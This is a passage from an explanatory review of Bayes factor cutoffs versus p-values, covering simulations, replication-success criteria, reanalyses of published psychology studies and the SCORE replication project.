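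Bayes factors can also vary when the data stay the same. For designs with several factors, software often estimates the Bayes factor by drawing random samples, so the result differs from run to run. Pfister (2021), in *Variability of Bayes Factor estimates in Bayesian analysis of variance*, measured these differences in simulated experiments with two groups of 22 people, each tested in two conditions. Pfister created 2,000 data sets, half of them with a real effect, and analyzed each one 100 times with the default settings. On average, the largest Bayes factor for a data set was 3.45 times the smallest when there was no effect and 2.27 times when there was one. For five data sets, some runs gave a Bayes factor above 3 and others gave one below 1/3. A researcher with such a data set could pass the cutoff by rerunning the same analysis with the same data and prior. Researchers can reduce this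 problem by running the analysis many times and reporting a trimmed average. When Pfister dropped the most extreme 5 percent of the runs at each end, the ratio fell to about 1.2.

### Simulations that compare the rules

If Bayes factors separated real effects from false ones better than p-values do, their cutoffs could have both a lower false share and higher power. Witt tested this in *Insights into Criteria for Statistical Significance from Signal Detection Analysis*, using a method that psychologists use to study how well people detect faint signals. The method measures how well a statistic distinguishes real effects from null ones separately from where the cutoff lies. Witt's measure was the area under a curve that plots detected effects against false alarms for every possible cutoff. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen real effect looks stronger than a randomly chosen null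 one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

Witt simulated 100 sets of 20 studies with 64 people per group. Half the studies had a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations, and half had none. The average area under the curve was .96 for both p-values and Bayes factors, and the two areas were identical in every set. Changing the prior on effect size, the prior odds, or the test to another common one did not alter this result. The areas had to match because the two kinds of cutoff are equivalent among studies of the same size. Switching from one to the other only moves the researcher to another point on the same curve, with fewer missed effects and more false alarms, or the reverse.

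Larger samples improved the separation. The area was .85 for studies with a power of .50 and .984 for studies with a power of .95. A single study with 105 people per group also did slightly better than two studies with 64 per group that both had to pass (.99 versus .97), even though the pair used more people in total.

Witt did find one advantage for Bayes factors. She looked for the cutoff that came closest to detecting every effect with no false alarms. The best p-value cutoff varied widely with sample size, from lenient for small studies to strict for large ones. A Bayes factor cutoff of 1 was the best or nearly the best at every size. The decision formula also gives a cutoff of 1 when the prior odds are even and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The conventional Bayes factor cutoff of 3 did worse than p < .05 with 64 people per group.

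Van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis (2019), in *True and false positive rates for different criteria of evaluating statistical evidence*, compared rules for approving drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration has typically required at least two significant trials, with no fixed limit on how many a company may run. It approved the antidepressant citalopram after five trials, only two of them significant. Van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis simulated sets of two, three or five trials with 20, 50, 100 or 400 people per arm. Effective drugs had effects of about 0.4 standard deviations, and the share of useless drugs was 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent. One rule approved a drug if at least two trials were significant in the right direction. The other pooled the data from all trials and approved the drug if the default Bayes factor was above a cutoff of 3, 10 or 50.

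With five trials of 20 people per arm, a Bayes factor cutoff of 50 led to approval of slightly more of the effective drugs and slightly fewer of the useless ones than the two-trial rule. The advantage shrank as the trials grew, and with 400 people per arm no difference was visible. With only two trials, the rules performed almost equally well at every trial size. Van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis describe the differences as often small or negligible, and suggest that the Bayes factor did better because it used all the data, while the two-trial rule counted each trial only as a yes or a no.

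A calculation supports their explanation. Suppose a drug has an effect of 0.4 and a company runs five trials with 20 people per arm. The two-trial rule approves this drug about 33 percent of the time and a useless drug 0.6 percent of the time. An ordinary significance test on all 200 people, with its cutoff set to approve useless drugs at the same rate, would approve the effective drug about 60 percent of the time. That gain comes entirely from combining the trials, since neither method uses a Bayes factor. With 400 people per arm, nearly every trial of an effective drug is significant, so there is nothing left to gain. The simulation is therefore good evidence against counting significant trials, but not evidence that a Bayes factor cutoff beats a p-value cutoff on the same data.

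### Judging whether a replication succeeded

Researchers also use Bayes factor cutoffs to decide whether a replication has confirmed an earlier finding. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2021), in *How best to quantify replication success?*, compared seven criteria on simulated studies. They drew 20,000 real effects averaging 0.5 standard deviations and 20,000 that were practically zero. The original studies had 25 to 100 participants, and each replication had twice as many as its original. They varied publication bias from none, with every original study published, to total, with only significant ones published, and counted how often replications met each criterion for success. The table shows five of the criteria.

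| Criterion for success | Total bias: no effect | Total bias: real effect | No bias: no effect | No bias: real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication has p < .05 | 6.2% | 97.9% | 2.8% | 95.4% |
| Replication has BF10 above 1 | 5.2% | 97.7% | 2.0% | 95.2% |
| Replication Bayes factor above 1 | 9.8% | 97.6% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Both studies combined have p < .05 | 40.5% | 99.8% | 5.9% | 97.6% |
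| Both studies combined have BF10 above 1 | 29.4% | 99.7% | 3.7% | 97.3% |

The Bayesian criteria did slightly better than their ordinary counterparts over most of the range of cutoffs. For example, a Bayes factor above 3 in the replication alone detected 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points more real effects than p < .01 at the same rate of false successes, barely more than the simulation's 0.3-point margin of error. The studies varied in size, so the p-value equivalent to a Bayes factor of 3 varied too, which may explain why the Bayes factor did any better.

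Publication bias made a much larger difference than the choice of statistic. Combining all the data helped in the drug trials, where the analysis included every trial. Here, when only significant originals were published, combining the original with its replication produced a false success for 29 percent of the null effects with a Bayes factor and 41 percent with a p-value. The replication data were unbiased, but neither statistic corrected for the selection of the original results.

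The replication Bayes factor in the table compares no effect with an effect like the one in the original study. It requires a significant original result, so Muradchanian and colleagues could calculate it only for total bias. It did worse than the default Bayes factor over the whole range of cutoffs, probably because its alternative hypothesis is based on an original estimate that selection has exaggerated.

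In *Replication Success Under Questionable Research Practices*, Freuli, Held and Heyard (2023) simulated p-hacked original studies. The simulated researchers reported the best of several outcomes, stopped early at a significant result, added covariates until the result was significant, or searched subgroups. Each practice had ten levels of severity, from zero to nine extra attempts. Only significant original studies were replicated, and the replications used none of these practices. Freuli and colleagues compared five criteria for replication success, including significance in both studies and a replication Bayes factor above 4. They chose 4 because it matched a one-sided p-value of .025 when the study had a power of .85 to detect the original effect.

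Without any hacking, the chance that a null effect produces two significant studies in a row is .025 × .025, or 1 in 1,600. One or two extra outcomes, looks at the data or subgroups doubled the false positive rate of the original studies, which led to more false successes under every criterion. When the replication was the same size as the original, the replication Bayes factor had the highest rate of false successes for all four hacking practices, followed by significance in both studies. It also had the highest rate without hacking, so part of the difference comes from its cutoff of 4, which was too lenient in this design. Choosing the replication's size based on the original result usually lowered the Bayes factor's rate of false successes.

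A version of the "sceptical p-value" produced the fewest false successes when researchers also used it to choose the size of the replication. It penalizes a replication whose effect is smaller than the original's, which is common after hacking. The paper discloses that Held invented the measure. This criterion also required larger replications, sometimes unreasonably large ones when the original researchers had stopped early at a significant result.

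## What published studies and replication projects show

Simulations of replication depend on assumptions about how many effects are real, how large they are and how researchers behave. Researchers can test Bayes factor cutoffs on published studies without making these assumptions. Several teams have calculated Bayes factors for results first reported with p-values, and some have checked how those results fared in new data.

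### The evidence in significant results

In 2011 Ruud Wetzels and colleagues calculated default Bayes factors for 855 t-tests that two experimental psychology journals had published in 2007. The p-values and Bayes factors almost always favored the same hypothesis, but they often differed in how strongly they favored it. Among the results with p between .01 and .05, 70 percent had a Bayes factor below 3.

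Aczel, Palfi and Szaszi (2017), in *Estimating the evidential value of significant results in psychological science*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They used test results that a computer program had extracted from psychology articles published between 1985 and 2016, and kept 287,424 significant t-tests and F-tests from 35,515 articles. They calculated a default Bayes factor for each, treating every test as a comparison of two separate groups, the design most favorable to an effect.

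| BF10 | Significant results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| above 10 | 157,184 | 54.7% |
| 3 to 10 | 61,579 | 21.4% |
| 1 to 3 | 65,677 | 22.9% |
| below 1 | 2,984 | 1.0% |

A cutoff of 3 would have kept about three quarters of these results, and a cutoff of 10 would have kept a little over half. For 123 results, the Bayes factor favored the null by at least 3 to 1, so the three-way rule and p < .05 led to opposite conclusions. The proportions changed little when Aczel and colleagues tried other priors.

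In published psychology, a default Bayes factor cutoff of 10 and the proposed p < .005 cutoff select almost the same findings. No result with p above .005 reached a Bayes factor of 10, while 94 percent of those with p below .005 did.

Aczel and colleagues also estimate that at least 82 percent of articles contain a significant result with a Bayes factor below 10. The articles contributed an average of eight tests each, and not all of those were main results, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Some were manipulation checks, which test whether participants noticed what the experimenter changed. These checks usually give large effects, so the main findings are probably weaker than the table suggests. The calculation also doesn't adjust for selective reporting, although some of the tests were chosen from a larger set of analyses that went unreported.

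*Bayes factor benefits for clinical psychology* reanalyzed 2,431 tests, including nonsignificant ones, from 272 studies in clinical research on children and adolescents. In 55 percent of the tests with correctly reported p-values, the Bayes factor did not strongly support the hypothesis inferred from the p-value. In 22 percent, it favored the opposite hypothesis.

### The Reproducibility Project reanalyzed

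These reanalyses measure the strength of the original evidence but don't show whether the findings were true. To examine that, Etz and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, analyzed 72 of the 100 studies that the Open Science Collaboration had repeated, each paired with its replication. These were the pairs with simple enough tests. They used the standard normal prior for both studies in a pair and counted only Bayes factors of 10 or more as strong evidence.

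The replication teams had registered their plans in advance and published every result. The originals had come through journals that prefer significant findings, so Etz and Vandekerckhove corrected their Bayes factors with a method that Guan and Vandekerckhove had developed. It considers four models of how journals behave:

- Journals publish all results equally often.
- Journals never publish nonsignificant results.
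- Journals publish nonsignificant results at some constant fraction of the rate for significant ones.
- The chance of publication falls exponentially as p rises above .05.

Assuming first an effect and then the null, each model multiplies the probability of a result by its chance of publication, then rescales so that the probabilities of all publishable results add up to 1. The corrected Bayes factor is the probability of the published result assuming an effect, averaged over the four models, divided by the same average assuming the null.

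The earlier example, a study of 100 people with a z-value of 2.8, has an ordinary Bayes factor of 4.8. If journals publish only significant results, a study of a true null is published 5 percent of the time, so rescaling makes every significant result 20 times as probable under the null. A study of a large real effect would nearly always be published, so rescaling barely changes what a large effect predicts. Under the model in which journals publish only significant results, the Bayes factor falls to about 0.46. If journals publish everything, it stays at 4.8. The corrected value lies between 0.46 and 4.8, and the publication models that best predict a significant result influence it most.

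The method assumes that selection for publication happens at p = .05 and that each study had only one analysis. It can correct for unpublished nonsignificant results, but not for researchers trying several outcome measures. Etz and Vandekerckhove acknowledge that none of the four models is likely to match the publication process exactly.

Before the correction, 31 of the 72 original studies had a Bayes factor of at least 10. After it, 19 did. Fifteen of the replications also had a Bayes factor of at least 10. The table groups the pairs by the original study's corrected Bayes factor.

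| Original's corrected BF10 | Pairs | Replication above 3 | Replication above 10 | Replication between 1/3 and 3 | Replication below 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 3 | 28 | 10 (36%) | 8 (29%) | 11 (39%) | 7 (25%) |
| below 3 | 44 | 10 (23%) | 7 (16%) | 16 (36%) | 18 (41%) |
| above 10 | 19 | 9 (47%) | 8 (42%) | 7 (37%) | 3 (16%) |
| below 10 | 53 | 11 (21%) | 7 (13%) | 20 (38%) | 22 (42%) |

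Of the 28 original studies with a Bayes factor above 3, only 10 had a replication that also exceeded 3, and 7 had a replication that led to a verdict for the null. The replication exceeded 3 for 9 of the 19 originals above 10, but for only one of the nine between 3 and 10. That was no better than the result for originals below 3, though nine studies are too few to prove much.

In 46 of the 72 pairs (64 percent), neither study provided strong evidence. Both did in 8 pairs, only the original in 11, and only the replication in 7. Etz and Vandekerckhove combine the pairs where neither or both studies provided strong evidence and report that 75 percent of the pairs gave similar amounts of evidence, but most of those pairs were similar only in that both studies' evidence was weak.

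Their explanation of the mismatches is more persuasive. In all 18 pairs where only one study provided strong evidence (11 originals and 7 replications), that study had more participants. They conclude that weak original evidence and publication bias can explain the failed replications without unknown differences between the experiments. The data fit that account, although studies this weak could also fail to detect real differences.

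No replication gave a Bayes factor of 10 for the null. With the prior used, a comparison of two groups needs almost 400 people to favor the null that strongly. In a separate analysis, Etz instead used the effect estimated in the original study as the alternative, and about 20 percent of the replications strongly favored the null.

### Replication rates by strength of the original result

Benjamin and colleagues supported their .005 proposal with data from replication projects in psychology and experimental economics. Machete (2026) recounts in *Statistical Significance Revisited* that results with p below .005 replicated about twice as often as those with p between .005 and .05. In Etz and Vandekerckhove's data, replications exceeded a Bayes factor of 3 about twice as often when the original study's Bayes factor was above 10 as when it was 10 or lower.

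These two findings are not independent, because their psychology studies come from the same project and the cutoffs pick out nearly the same share of them. In the subset that Vu and Faridani used, 44 percent of the original results had p of .005 or less, and 43 percent of Etz and Vandekerckhove's originals reached a Bayes factor of 10 before the correction. Both comparisons show that stronger results replicate better, but not that the Bayes factor is the better measure of strength. To test that, researchers would have to replicate results on which the two cutoffs disagree, such as those with p below .005 and a Bayes factor below 10. Aczel and colleagues' collection contains roughly 10,000 of them.

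Vu and Faridani's estimates for psychology show the same doubling, from 22 percent at p = .05 to 44 percent at p = .005. They scored forecasts of 70 replications by squared error, where 0 is perfect. Their method scored 0.216 and the prediction markets 0.220, but in psychology both scored 0.243, hardly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50 percent. The method is right about average replication rates, but an original p-value is a weak guide to whether a particular psychology finding will replicate.

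Vu and Faridani estimated repeat rates for 21,740 test statistics from 684 economics articles, without running replications. For a result with p = .05, the estimated chance of reaching p < .05 again was 34 percent in randomized trials and 43 to 50 percent in observational studies. They attribute most of the difference to the observational studies' larger samples.

The literatures with the largest samples had the most repeatable results at p = .05, but default Bayes factors treat p = .05 as weaker evidence in larger studies, as in the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. The mismatch probably arises because economists with large data sets often study effects that are small in standard deviations, and the default prior gives such effects little weight. This doesn't refute the Bayes factor, because the comparison is between literatures rather than studies of one question, and repeating a flawed observational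 analysis would reproduce its bias. But it suggests that a cutoff with a default prior would discard many repeatable results in fields that study small effects with large samples.

### Bayes factor criteria in the SCORE project

The largest recent test is the replication part of SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. 49 percent of the papers replicated by the usual standard of a significant result in the original direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from .25 in the original studies to .10 in the replications.

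Tyner and colleagues judged the replications by 13 criteria, three of which used Bayes factors. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) lists the cutoffs. Papers with several claims count fractionally in the totals, and not every criterion could be applied to every paper.

| Criterion for success | Papers that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replication significant in the original direction | 80.8 of 164 | 49% |
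| BF10 above 10 in the replication alone | 55.7 of 157 | 35% |
| Replication Bayes factor above 1 | 75.8 of 153 | 50% |
| BF10 above 3 in both studies combined | 90.3 of 153 | 59% |
| Both studies combined significant | 114.5 of 153 | 75% |

The three Bayesian success rates range from 35 to 59 percent because they use different data and different cutoffs. The 35 percent rate is low even though the project calculated that Bayes factor under a range of priors and kept the largest value. Under any prior that treats positive and negative effects alike, a Bayes factor of 10 requires a p-value below about .014, so this criterion was stricter than p < .05. The replication Bayes factor gave almost the same success rate as statistical significance.

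A replication can also fail these criteria when the effect is real. The replications had a median power of 99.6 percent to detect effects as large as those originally reported, but the original estimates were usually too large. With the typical sample of about 550 participants, a true correlation of .10 reaches p < .05 only about 65 percent of the time.

van Aert and colleagues tested the criteria on effects of known size, using SCORE's sample sizes and assuming that every original was significant. They set the cutoff for the replication Bayes factor at 3, higher than the project's own. When there was no effect, it declared a success less than 5 percent of the time. When the true correlation was .1 in both studies, it needed replications of about 2,200 people to recognize the effect reliably. It also did badly when a large original study had a true correlation of .3 and the replication one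 of .1, because the smaller effect looked more like no effect than like the original. They conclude that one original and one replication of typical size often don't contain enough information for a verdict on replication success.

Combining an original study with its replication adds information but also brings in the original's bias. With a median-sized original and replication and no true effect, the Bayesian combination still gave an average estimated correlation of .043. The 59 percent in the table and the 75 percent are therefore probably too high. Methods that accounted for the selection of significant originals removed nearly all of this bias.

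### Do Bayes factors cluster just above the cutoffs?

If researchers push their results past a cutoff, published values should pile up on the favorable side of it. Hartgerink, van Aert and colleagues (2016) examined 258,050 test results from 30,710 articles in eight psychology journals and found this pattern just below p = .05. There appears to be no comparable study of published Bayes factors around 3 or 10.

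Checking whether researchers push results just past a Bayes factor of 3 will require the Bayes factors that articles report. A search through p-values would probably miss the pattern. The p-value equivalent to a Bayes factor of 3 depends on the sample size and the prior, so these results would be scattered over a wide range of p-values.

*When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that selective reporting can leave no trace in the test statistics when researchers judge from their data how large the true effect is and report accordingly. For example, if they publish each result with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the effect exceeds some size, the published t-values have the same distribution as those of a field that reports everything but studies larger effects. Selection by a sharp cutoff is easier to detect, at least among studies of similar size that use the same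 prior.

Even a visible cluster of Bayes factors just past the cutoff for supporting the null would be hard to interpret, because honestly run small studies also produce such values. In the three *Psychological Science* articles that Simonsohn reanalyzed on the blog Data Colada, the Bayes factors were all a little below 1/3 (BF01 a little above 3). With 16 participants and the standard normal prior, BF01 can't exceed 4.1, and when there is no effect, about 59 percent of studies give a value between 3 and 4.1.

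There is some evidence that researchers don't hide every result that misses the cutoff. *Diagnosing the misuse of the Bayes factor in applied research* (Tendeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports 429 Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 in 167 published articles. Nobody knows how many others went unpublished.

### Findings that researchers selected by p-value

In all these replication projects, the original researchers were mostly aiming for p < .05. About 92 percent of the original results in Etz and Vandekerckhove's sample were significant, as were 96 percent of the original SCORE results that van Aert and colleagues analyzed. The projects therefore test a Bayes factor cutoff as a filter applied afterwards, not as the rule that researchers were trying to satisfy.

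A default Bayes factor above 3 nearly always comes with p < .05, so the published literature should contain most of the findings that a Bayes factor cutoff would have accepted. But a researcher who searched for p < .05 could stop as soon as the p-value reached .049, and a cutoff of 3 applied later easily removes such results. If journals had required a Bayes factor above 3, the same researcher could have kept searching until one turned up, as Simonsohn's simulated researcher did. Original studies with Bayes factors above 3 or 10 may therefore have replicated more often than they would have if researchers had been aiming for those values. Such a rule might also lead researchers to run larger studies, and the existing data can't show which effect would be stronger.

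The projects also provide almost no evidence about verdicts for the null, because they set out to replicate positive findings. Only one of the original studies that Etz and Vandekerckhove analyzed had a corrected Bayes factor below 1/3, and its replication gave a Bayes factor above 10 in favor of an effect.

No study appears to have tried to replicate a set of findings that researchers declared because a Bayes factor passed a cutoff. Until recently, there were too few such findings. The Reproducibility Project drew on articles from 2008, and Schimmack found only two suitable articles in *Psychological Science* up to 2015. According to Replication Index's *Bayes factors do not solve the credibility problem in psychology* (2016), one of them rested on a single study with a Bayes factor of 7.4 and did not specify the alternative hypothesis. Enough articles now use Bayes factors for a proper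 test, which would need a random sample of effects declared at a Bayes factor above 3, a comparison group declared at p < .05 in studies of similar size, and replications much larger than the originals.
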